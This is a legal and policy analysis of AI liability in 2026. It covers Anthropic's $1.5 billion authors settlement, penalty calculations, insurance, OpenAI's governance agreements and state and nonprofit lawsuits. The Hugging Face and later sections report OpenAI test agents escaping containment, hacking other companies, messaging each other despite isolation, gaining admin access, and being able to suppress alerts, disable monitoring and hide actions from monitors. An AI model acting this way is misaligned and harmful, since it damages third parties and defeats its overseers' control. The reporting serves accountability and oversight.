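Three writers sued Anthropic in 2024 on behalf of a large group of authors and publishers. In June 2025, Judge Alsup excused training on lawfully acquired books but not the copies Anthropic had taken from pirate libraries, so the company faced a trial over damages. American copyright law lets a judge or jury award damages for each work without proof of lost sales, normally at least $750 and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. At those rates, damages for the 482,460 works covered by the eventual settlement would range from about $362 million to $72 billion.

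Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was only $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. A verdict near the top of the range could have bankrupted the company and left the authors with much less than the jury awarded. Both sides therefore had good reason to settle, and they did so within about three months of the ruling.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, approved the $1.5 billion settlement on July 20, 2026. It pays about $3,000 per work before costs, four times the usual minimum. Some authors thought this was too little compared with the $150,000 maximum. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports the judge's answer that even a verdict of many billions would have been risky for them, because courts have repeatedly warned that very large combined awards may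 violate the defendant's right to due process.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that rightsholders claimed payment for 91.3% of the works covered by the settlement, and that by some estimates fewer than 10% of eligible people usually take part in such settlements. Fewer claims would not have saved Anthropic any money, because the unclaimed money would have gone to the other claimants. This makes the settlement a better deterrent than one that returns unclaimed money to the company.

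The $1.5 billion settlement looked large when Anthropic agreed to it, at about a third of the company's 2025 revenue. It was less than 5% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was $33.24 billion according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). By the end of October, Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached $81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), which made the settlement equal to about a week's revenue. Anthropic is also paying in four instalments that end in September 2027, as Silicon Canals reported.

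A better test of deterrence is to compare the settlement with what it would have cost to obey the law. At an assumed $30 a copy, Anthropic could have bought one copy of every work on the list for about $14 million, or 1% of the $1.5 billion settlement. By that comparison, a developer should now buy its books. But buying and scanning half a million books takes time, and in a business growing this fast, a few months' head start could be worth more than the settlement. Nobody has shown that piracy gave Anthropic such a head start, but if it did, the settlement may have been too small to make the company regret pirating the books.

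The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy its copies of the pirated files, except any it is legally required to preserve. This may have little practical effect on Claude, because Anthropic has said it did not use either pirated collection to train any model it has sold.

The case left open whether AI companies may train on copyrighted books without permission. Alsup, the trial judge, concluded that they may if they acquire the books lawfully, but other judges don't have to follow him, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review his conclusion. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the rest of the industry avoided a precedent it was dreading. The authors gave up only their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed works up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over anything Claude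 writes and anything Anthropic has done since.

The Third Circuit's September 2026 ruling against Ross doesn't settle whether a company can legally train a chatbot on purchased books, because the court distinguished Ross's legal search tool from generative AI. While the law remains unclear, a company doing this may reasonably treat possible damages as a business cost to estimate rather than a reason to stop.

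### What counts as one violation

The total civil penalty in a state's lawsuit can depend more on what the court counts as a violation than on the amount per violation. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant in its suit over AI agents that escaped from testing. IBTimes UK reports that the state has named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and has left room to add up to 100 more. California says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

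| If each violation is | Number | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that took part in the Hugging Face hack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| A user misled about safety | 1 million | $5 billion |

The figure of 700 agents comes from the state's complaint, and the million users are hypothetical. OpenAI told investors in October that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $50 billion, according to The Paypers. At that rate it would take in $400,000 in about four minutes and $5 billion in just over five weeks.

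California's statute does not define a violation, so the judge will have to decide what counts as one. The state has a reason to emphasise its claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety, because one statement can mislead millions of people, and each of them could count as a violation. Agents that break into a few companies may do much more damage but lead to a smaller penalty. The judge can also award less than $2,500 per violation. The state's demand that OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct doesn't depend on the number of violations, but California would have to show which profits came from unsafe testing.

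Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). At that rate, the penalties for a million violations would total $10 billion.

Oregon's suit over ChatGPT and children asks for at least $2.035 billion, which the state describes as its injury from OpenAI's alleged negligence and public nuisance. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that civil penalties for deliberate violations of the state's consumer law would be added to that sum. Attorney General Dan Rayfield based the $2.035 billion on the number of children in Oregon who use ChatGPT or have access to it, according to Infobae's *Oregón demanda a OpenAI por USD 2.035 millones* (2026).

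This gives Oregon a large claim without an argument over what counts as a violation, but the state will have to prove the injury, which will be hard to do for children who could have used ChatGPT but never did. KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reported that Rayfield also said no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit. The $2.035 billion is best read as an opening demand. Even the full amount would equal only about two weeks of OpenAI's revenue at its October rate, though similar awards to several states would be a much larger burden.

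A settlement with a modest payment can also require a much more important change to a product. The Oregon Attorney General's *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026) describes a $125 million settlement with Meta that limits how long children can use Instagram and Facebook each day, blocks overnight use and stops notifications during school hours. These limits directly reduce children's use of the two apps, which a payment of this size alone would be unlikely to do.

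### Weil's proposal to punish near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance, and has proposed ways around the judgment-proof problem. He calls a risk uninsurable if it could cause harm so large that no court could in practice make the company pay for it. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he suggests that courts award punitive damages before such a catastrophe, when a company causes a smaller harm that could easily have been part of something much worse.

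In the earlier example, society faces a 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion without the precaution, an expected loss of $10 billion. A developer with $100 billion to lose bears only $100 million of that expected loss and can ignore the other $9.9 billion. Suppose the same carelessness also creates a 20% chance of a near miss that does $10 million of damage, and the precaution would halve that chance to 10%. A court could make the developer face the missing $9.9 billion by awarding punitive damages of $49.5 billion after each near miss, because 20% of $49.5 billion is $9.9 billion.

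The precaution would then save the developer 10% of $49.5 billion, or $4.95 billion, in punitive damages. It would save another $50 million from the lower risk of catastrophe. The total is $5 billion, the same as the benefit to society, so the developer would spend the $2 billion.

Weil's proposal could easily fail. If a near miss had only a 2% chance of happening, the award would have to be $495 billion, which Weil acknowledges the developer could not pay. Some catastrophes may come without warning, and his method would give the company no extra reason to prevent those. Courts would also need a credible estimate of how close each near miss came to disaster, and experts would disagree widely about that.

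American law is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. An award of $49.5 billion for $10 million of damage would be almost 5,000 times the compensation. A state legislature could not remove that limit, because it comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, whereas Weil would use them to make a company pay for risk.

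The Hugging Face hack looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind, because more capable or more destructive agents might have done far worse. An ordinary damages award would cover only what Hugging Face lost. Punitive damages, even within the Supreme Court's usual limit, would make OpenAI pay for more than the harm it caused. They would still reflect the catastrophic risk poorly, but better than ordinary damages would.

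### Whether anyone will insure the risk

Weil has also proposed requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Shavell's 1986 paper explains why they may not buy enough voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 buys cover for a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses they would not have had to bear without insurance. An uninsured company with limited assets can leave its victims to bear the losses it can't pay.

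Compulsory insurance would make the company pay for more of the risk in advance, through its premiums. An insurer that can see what precautions companies take can charge careless ones more, which gives them a reason to be careful. If the insurer can't see them, Shavell (2005) warns, the company may become less careful because somebody else will pay. Shavell also considered minimum asset requirements, which would allow only companies with enough money into a dangerous business. But no company has $10 trillion, so requiring enough to cover the worst case would amount to a ban.

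Insurance could work well for frequent, moderate harms that insurers can learn to price. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) recommends insurance for small companies that sell AI legal advice, with premiums based on how often their systems make mistakes. Such a company can have few assets but serve thousands of people, so one systematic error could easily bankrupt it. Each customer also gives the insurer more evidence about the error rate.

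Insurers have almost no evidence about catastrophic risks and may not have enough money to cover them. In the registration statement it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that after a catastrophic AI incident, "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Anthropic also says it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. This is an unusually plain statement that the victims of a catastrophe might not be paid, though it isn't a forecast, because companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in such documents.

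Similarly, OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in 2025 and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. That insurance would have covered less than a quarter of Anthropic's settlement with authors.

Insurers are also excluding AI from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies that insurers had filed across 49 states by mid-2026. Some new AI-specific policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. That could exclude most frontier models, since Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control what a model does.

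A law could still require as much insurance as the market will sell. This would help victims of harms in the hundreds of millions of dollars and give insurers a financial reason to ask about safety. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires insurance for American nuclear power plants. The act makes compensation more reliable, but it also limits what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident, so operators don't bear the full cost of a disaster. An AI law with the same terms would leave the worst risks to regulators.

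### What lawsuits cost and whom they discourage

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to relying on lawsuits at all. Its essay *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* reports that the costs of the American tort system, which handles claims for injury and other private wrongs, grew by 7% a year between 2016 and 2022, almost twice as fast as the economy. It adds that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar go to lawyers and administration.

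The growth figure appears to come from *Tort Costs in America*, a study published by the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits. The study counts compensation to victims as part of the cost, so growth doesn't by itself mean waste. Its 2022 edition estimated that about 47% of the cost doesn't reach claimants. That is an expensive way to deliver compensation, but the share is well below R Street's figure, whose origin is less clear.

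The authors' lawyers in the Anthropic case took much less. They first asked for 20% of the fund, then 12.5%, and the judge gave them about 6.8%, or $101.56 million. She withheld a tenth of that until they account for how the money was distributed. These figures exclude Anthropic's defence costs. The case was also unusually efficient, since one set of lawyers won the same kind of payment for hundreds of thousands of works. A family suing over one death has to pay for its own experts and its own argument about causation, so R Street's complaint about overhead is more persuasive in such cases.

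R Street worries more about products that companies never release. Several firms may contribute to one AI system, and none of them can predict which one a court will blame. R Street expects them to respond with cautious designs and more lawyers, which large companies can afford and start-ups can't. It says autonomous cars are roughly ten times safer than human drivers, so more people would die if lawsuits over the remaining crashes kept those cars off the road.

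Van der Merwe and colleagues accept part of this argument. A developer pays for the harm it causes but collects only some of the benefit it creates, so liability for every harm could discourage models that do more good than harm. They think this is more likely under strict liability than under negligence. A maker of autonomous cars sued for negligence could defend itself by showing that it had designed and tested its cars carefully.

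R Street also complains that arbitration clauses and strict rules on standing keep many injured people out of court, which is in tension with its warning about a flood of lawsuits. Both can be true if the system admits weak claims and excludes strong ones, but then the answer is to screen claims better, not just to reduce their number. R Street accepts that companies should be liable when a defective AI system causes a tangible injury. For other risks, it prefers industry standards, testing and disclosure that increase with the danger, and supervised trials of new products. Without penalties, those measures depend heavily on companies' willingness to cooperate.

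Weil also acknowledges that his approach could lead some developers to leave a country that made them pay for much more of the risk. That country's courts could still rule against a foreign developer that injured people there, but might be unable to collect if the developer kept its assets abroad. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. He adds that liability does little to fund safety research that every developer could use, so he would support that research with prizes or public subsidies.

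The safe harbours that Wilf-Townsend suggests would reduce companies' uncertainty about liability. A start-up could follow set safety rules instead of guessing what a jury might think years later. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of this protection because it would give companies less reason to do anything the rules did not require. The best precautions in AI change every few months, so companies could end up following outdated rules that also protect them from liability to the people they harm.

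## Promises and court orders about how models are built

A company can pay damages and keep building models the same way. Some state officials and nonprofits have therefore tried to control how OpenAI and its competitors train and test their models. California and Delaware negotiated first, and in 2025 OpenAI accepted conditions that let a committee of its nonprofit halt the release of a model. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026, several states and a group of nonprofits asked courts to restrict development directly. By mid-November no judge had granted any of those requests.

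### The 2025 agreements with California and Delaware

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI, a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, could not easily restructure over their objections. WTOP's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reported that, after talks with both offices, OpenAI had dropped a plan to give its for-profit arm more control and was seeking approval for a revised version. That September, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware wrote to the company that recent deaths linked to chatbots were "unacceptable", that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that their offices would enforce this requirement.

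Bonta and Jennings could change how the company governed itself just by withholding their approval, whereas a plaintiff normally has to win a case first.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, sets out the state's terms. The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of shares. Those shares matter because the nonprofit owns only about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and must ignore the cost to shareholders.

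The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has the right to approve what the company does in this area. It can halt a model's release even when the model falls within the company's own risk limits. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board. OpenAI also promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only the nonprofit.

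Bonta's office must get 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its special shares or a move out of California. The office can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet with the office every quarter. Delaware's terms are similar. Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists a promise to put public safety ahead of shareholders' interests among them, and Jennings also gets advance notice of major changes in governance.

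Only Bonta's office and OpenAI are parties to the California agreement, which gives users, employees and donors no right to enforce it. Either party can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone. But the agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would have to persuade a judge to order OpenAI to comply. Bonta might also be able to reopen the matter if OpenAI withheld anything material, because he agreed not to oppose the restructuring on condition that it had told him everything material.

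### How the promises have worked

Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay two models, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony appears in a review of the agreements by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. The group welcomes the delays but points out that OpenAI has not explained when or why they happened.

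The rest of the review is less encouraging. By September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the additional nonprofit-only director. It had appointed two new directors, but they serve on both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. The group also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to help the committee, whose members work part-time. A part-time committee without staff depends heavily on the company to tell it what is going wrong.

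The agreements establish who decides about safety, but they contain almost no requirements for how OpenAI should train or test a model, so even full compliance would do little to control either. If the company's directors approved a dangerous test, the state would have to prove that they were thinking about money instead of the mission, which is very hard.

OpenAI makes more specific promises in its own documents, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with that law and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework is narrower than the company's existing Preparedness Framework. It mostly covers models that OpenAI has deployed to others, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used only inside OpenAI and calls for a halt to development when a model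 reaches a critical level of dangerous capability. The state can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, and enforcing companies' own promises in this way gives them a reason to promise less.

### The Hugging Face incident

States went to court over an incident involving at least one model that OpenAI had not released. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, for about two and a half days. The roughly 700 agents involved ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private software. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only days later, after Hugging Face had detected the attack, and disclosed the incident on July 21.

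There had been earlier signs of trouble. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures, says that agents meant to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since May. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The company has acknowledged that its monitors of models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

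Those details will matter in court, because a company's defense is much weaker if it could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI has said that the nonprofit's safety committee is overseeing the company's investigation, but it has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures.

Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena a year after approving its restructuring. California sued the company, though not for breach of the 2025 agreement.

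### California's complaint and OpenAI's reply

California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI nonprofit and the company under the Unfair Competition Law on November 16, 2026. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing and of letting its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The complaint says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. If a judge accepts this, OpenAI's public statements about safety would in practice bind it even where no safety law applies.

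California's other claim is public nuisance. It argues that unsafe testing could hurt companies, public bodies and people online far more than it benefits society, according to IBTimes UK. The complaint says other agents broke into databases of widely used code and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and that some gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems.

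In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", counting the losses of control in testing that OpenAI had admitted to the state. His description may make the incidents sound worse than they were, since they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and some may have been trivial. But the number makes it harder for OpenAI to present the July attack as a freak accident.

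California wants money from OpenAI and a court order requiring it to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI would struggle to argue that these measures are impossible, because it says it has already done much of this work.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that every major lab has identified the same problem. He also said the company had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions, according to the Associated Press.

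He is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. Anthropic paused some training after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), and Meta's models have also got into other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. But other labs' failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI told the truth about its own testing. And if every lab has the same problem, that is a good argument for binding all of them rather than leaving OpenAI alone.

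### Three broader requests

California is asking for safer testing. Three other sets of plaintiffs want courts to decide whether companies may build certain models at all.

| Plaintiff | Date in 2026 | Companies | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | September 28 | OpenAI | No new models without independent safeguards and approval |
| Eight states | October 14 | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values |
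| Four nonprofits | November 12 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division | No model more capable than the company's best current one |
| California | November 16 | OpenAI | Monitoring and secure testing environments |

Florida added its request for a limit on new models to the lawsuit over ChatGPT that it had filed in June. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) describes a 39-page motion for a temporary injunction, filed in a state court in Highlands County. Florida also asks the judge to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT, ban misleading claims about its safety and stop it from drawing users into longer conversations. A judge could grant those requests and refuse the limit on new models, which is less related to the harm to users that Florida originally sued over.

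Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, argues that OpenAI has more or less consented to the order he is seeking. Sam Altman had joined other AI leaders in calling for the industry to slow down, and Uthmeier's brief describes its request as a rare one that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). The argument is clever but weak, because a company can want every developer to slow down together without agreeing to stop alone. Pusateri responded to Florida that policies should apply to the whole industry.

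The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to bar it from developing self-improving AI, meaning models that help build better models, unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. There is no accepted test for such alignment, so the order could amount to a ban. OpenAI has written that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

The nonprofits' suit, brought by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, is the most ambitious. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the plaintiffs want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. The freeze would last until the companies prove that the technology is under human control, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development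 of new AI models*.

Like California, the nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law. They say the companies violate state policies that promote the safe development of frontier AI, forbid public nuisances and protect computers from unauthorised access. They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Without that law, a company might argue that nobody had told the agents to attack anyone.

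Florida's motion was still pending on November 12, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The nonprofits sued that day, and California sued four days later, so judges have had little time to consider either case.

### Whether lawsuits made OpenAI pause

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice during these months. The later pause was probably not a response to legal pressure, because the company announced it three days before Florida filed its motion.

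| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI shuts down a service used for training |
| About August 4 | Fifteen states demand that it stop the tests that led to the hack |
| August 18 | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training and says its largest run is on hold |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its largest run |
| About September 20 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
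| September 25 | OpenAI announces that pause |
| September 28 | Florida asks for an injunction |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training |

The July shutdown came after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. About two weeks later, 15 attorneys general told the company to stop the tests until it could show that it could run them safely. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes their letter, in which they also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and protect employees who reported harmful conduct. The letter was not a court order, so OpenAI could have ignored the demand to stop the tests.

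The summer pause applied to reinforcement learning on the models OpenAI meant to deploy next. In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework. The post does not mention lawsuits or the states' letter. A White House official said that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

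In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause. OpenAI had already paused training for about a week when Florida asked a judge to intervene.

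The incidents are enough to explain OpenAI's pauses, and Anthropic also paused after incidents of its own. Fear of being sued may still have had some influence, perhaps by making the pauses longer or making OpenAI more willing to announce them. By September, Alabama had been investigating OpenAI for about a month, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI cited the September pause in its dispute with Florida. Pusateri responded to the motion by saying that the company had already stopped and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It resumed three days after Florida filed. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think the new safeguards were ready, but it made that decision alone. Axios reports that Anthropic had once committed to pausing if its models became too capable for it to control, and weakened that commitment in February 2026. Plaintiffs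 who want a pause to last therefore have good reason to ask for a court order.

### Whether a judge would freeze development

To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Musk's request failed this test in 2025. The nonprofits sued in California state court, where judges usually ask only how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime. The same considerations come up under both tests.

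#### Likely success

The nonprofits first have to show that the companies have injured them. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and models that don't yet exist have not caused any such loss. The plaintiffs therefore say they are already injured because they must spend resources responding to almost daily crises caused by rapid AI development. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar injury from a doctors' group that had diverted staff time to counter an insurer's policy. The nonprofits have a fair chance of meeting this requirement if they can show that the spending was separate from the lawsuit.

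Winning on the substance will be harder. They argue that state policy favours safe development of frontier AI, but SB 53 pursues that policy through published frameworks and incident reports. The companies can reply that legislators considered the danger and chose not to stop anyone from building models. The claim about unauthorised access to computers is stronger because there have been victims, but the best-known incidents involve OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and a judge may see less reason to restrain Google or SpaceX. A judge who finds unlawful hacking would also be more likely to order secure testing than to forbid all more capable models, including those that companies test safely.

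Much of the complaint consists of warnings from the companies' own leaders. These are better evidence than the material behind some of Musk's claims, because courts can usually admit a company's own statements against it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk's material included hearsay and media reports, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big*. But a general warning proves little about a particular model. Musk's remark in a 2023 interview that AI could destroy civilisation, for example, does not establish that SpaceX's next model will be dangerous.

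#### Irreparable harm

If an AI system killed a large part of humanity, no court could repair the harm with money. The plaintiffs can support this point with Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. They would have difficulty showing that the harm is likely, as federal courts require, rather than just possible.

Suppose a judge concluded that a new model had a 1% chance of killing a billion people before the trial. The expected loss would be 10 million lives, and most people would want the model stopped, but the harm would still be very unlikely. The usual legal test handles this kind of risk badly, and judges have little precedent for applying it to a risk this large. They also have no agreed method for estimating the probability.

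Further hacking is much easier to predict. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has reported more than 80 losses of control and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This record supports an order to secure the tests more than it supports a general freeze, because better containment might prevent the hacking at far lower cost.

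#### The balance of hardships and the public interest

A freeze would let the five companies keep selling their current models, and OpenAI has shown that it can survive a pause of several weeks. But a preliminary injunction can last until after a trial, which may be years away. In a business that changes this fast, the companies would probably lose most of what they were fighting for even if they won at trial.

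The plaintiffs would face a large cost too. California courts normally require a private party that obtains a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which covers the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Four nonprofits could not cover losses at five of the world's largest AI companies, so the judge would have to set the bond far below the possible losses, which the companies would call unfair. Florida and California have an advantage because states do not have to post a bond.

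To assess the public interest, a judge would have to weigh the risk of a disaster against uncertain medical, scientific and economic benefits. The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale partly because it fears losing ground to China. Many judges would hesitate to overrule that choice early in a lawsuit, with little evidence before them.

The freeze request will therefore probably fail, at least at this stage. California's request has a better chance because the harm is more certain, the remedy fits the harm more closely, and compliance would burden OpenAI much less.

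### Who would carry out the order

A judge willing to freeze development would have to define what the freeze covered. The nonprofits want to forbid systems "more capable" than current ones, but models improve unevenly. A new model might be better at biology and worse at hacking than its predecessor, or score the same on every test while costing a tenth as much to run. Lawyers would therefore argue about whether each new version was allowed. Judges regularly decide technical cases with the help of experts, but they usually rule on past events rather than on each step of a continuing research programme.

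Somebody would also have to check that the companies obeyed. Phil Aronyanu, the founder of the Irreplaceable Education Fund, accepts that a pause needs a clear list of forbidden work, a way to verify compliance and consequences for violations. He wants government inspectors with the power to halt work, not just limits on public releases. This is sensible, but it is a job for a regulator. A judge can appoint an outside monitor and fine a company for contempt, but has no staff who can inspect training runs.

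Outside experts could do some of this work. In October 2026 the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. A court order could require verification. It would also need to require more than a working monitor, because OpenAI reported that month that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

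Preemption is a smaller obstacle for now because Congress has passed no law on how companies may develop frontier models, but it has considered overriding state AI laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* describes a failed proposal to ban enforcement of such laws for ten years, and a November 2025 letter from 36 attorneys general opposing another attempt. A future federal statute could cancel a state judge's order, depending on its wording.

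The hardest objection is that some developers are beyond the reach of American courts. If the five companies stopped, others would carry on, and some might be less careful. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards. OpenAI expects that many models from outside the company, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking ability of its own.

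The nonprofits partly meet this objection by suing five companies together. None of the five would lose ground to the others, whereas Florida and the eight states would restrain only OpenAI. To address foreign developers, the Irreplaceable Education Fund proposes that the United States negotiate a verifiable agreement with China. It also wants Congress to freeze new development, and says the courts need to protect people in the meantime. But a court cannot make the two governments agree, and the freeze would take effect long before any treaty did. Supporters of the freeze would have to believe that the most dangerous models will come from these five companies, or that other developers would slow down without the five companies' research to copy.

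An order on safe testing largely avoids the problem, because competitors gain little if OpenAI has to keep its agents off other people's servers. OpenAI also can't excuse its own carelessness by pointing out that foreign developers are careless.

### Meta's settlement over teenagers

States have obtained detailed changes from a technology company before. In August 2026, Meta settled with states over teenagers' use of its platforms. California was among the states that had sued, alleging that Meta deliberately designed its products to addict young people, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*.

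The settlement's limits on daily use, overnight use and school-hours notifications are easier to enforce than most of the requests against AI developers. A state can find out whether a child's phone received a notification during a lesson without understanding Meta's recommendation software. Parents can check at home, and Meta can comply without abandoning its business. The states also did not have to prove which features had harmed which children, because Meta agreed to the limits. OpenAI's 2025 promises were also negotiated, but they mostly concern directors and committees, whose work outsiders rarely see.

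A settlement over AI testing could set terms as precise as Meta's, and OpenAI has already published some standards that would suit one. In an August post, OpenAI said it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. If staff cannot determine within another 30 minutes whether one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

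A judge could turn those standards into binding terms without deciding how dangerous AI is. But no parent can see whether OpenAI has switched its monitors on, so the settlement would need an independent auditor with access to the company's records. It would also need a way to update the terms, because a 30-minute delay may be tolerable with today's agents but far too long with next year's. OpenAI should not be able to defend an unsafe test by showing that it met a standard from 2026.

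## Lawsuits that AI companies bring, and lawsuits against AI laws

AI companies also use the courts themselves, and some of their lawsuits would leave them with fewer rules to obey. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged AI laws in three states, and the Trump administration has backed it in two of them. While defending itself against Musk, OpenAI demanded documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets, and Anthropic sued the federal government for labelling it a security risk. Suing isn't always a way to escape accountability, because governments also break the law and a court may be the only body that can make them stop.

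### xAI and California's disclosure law

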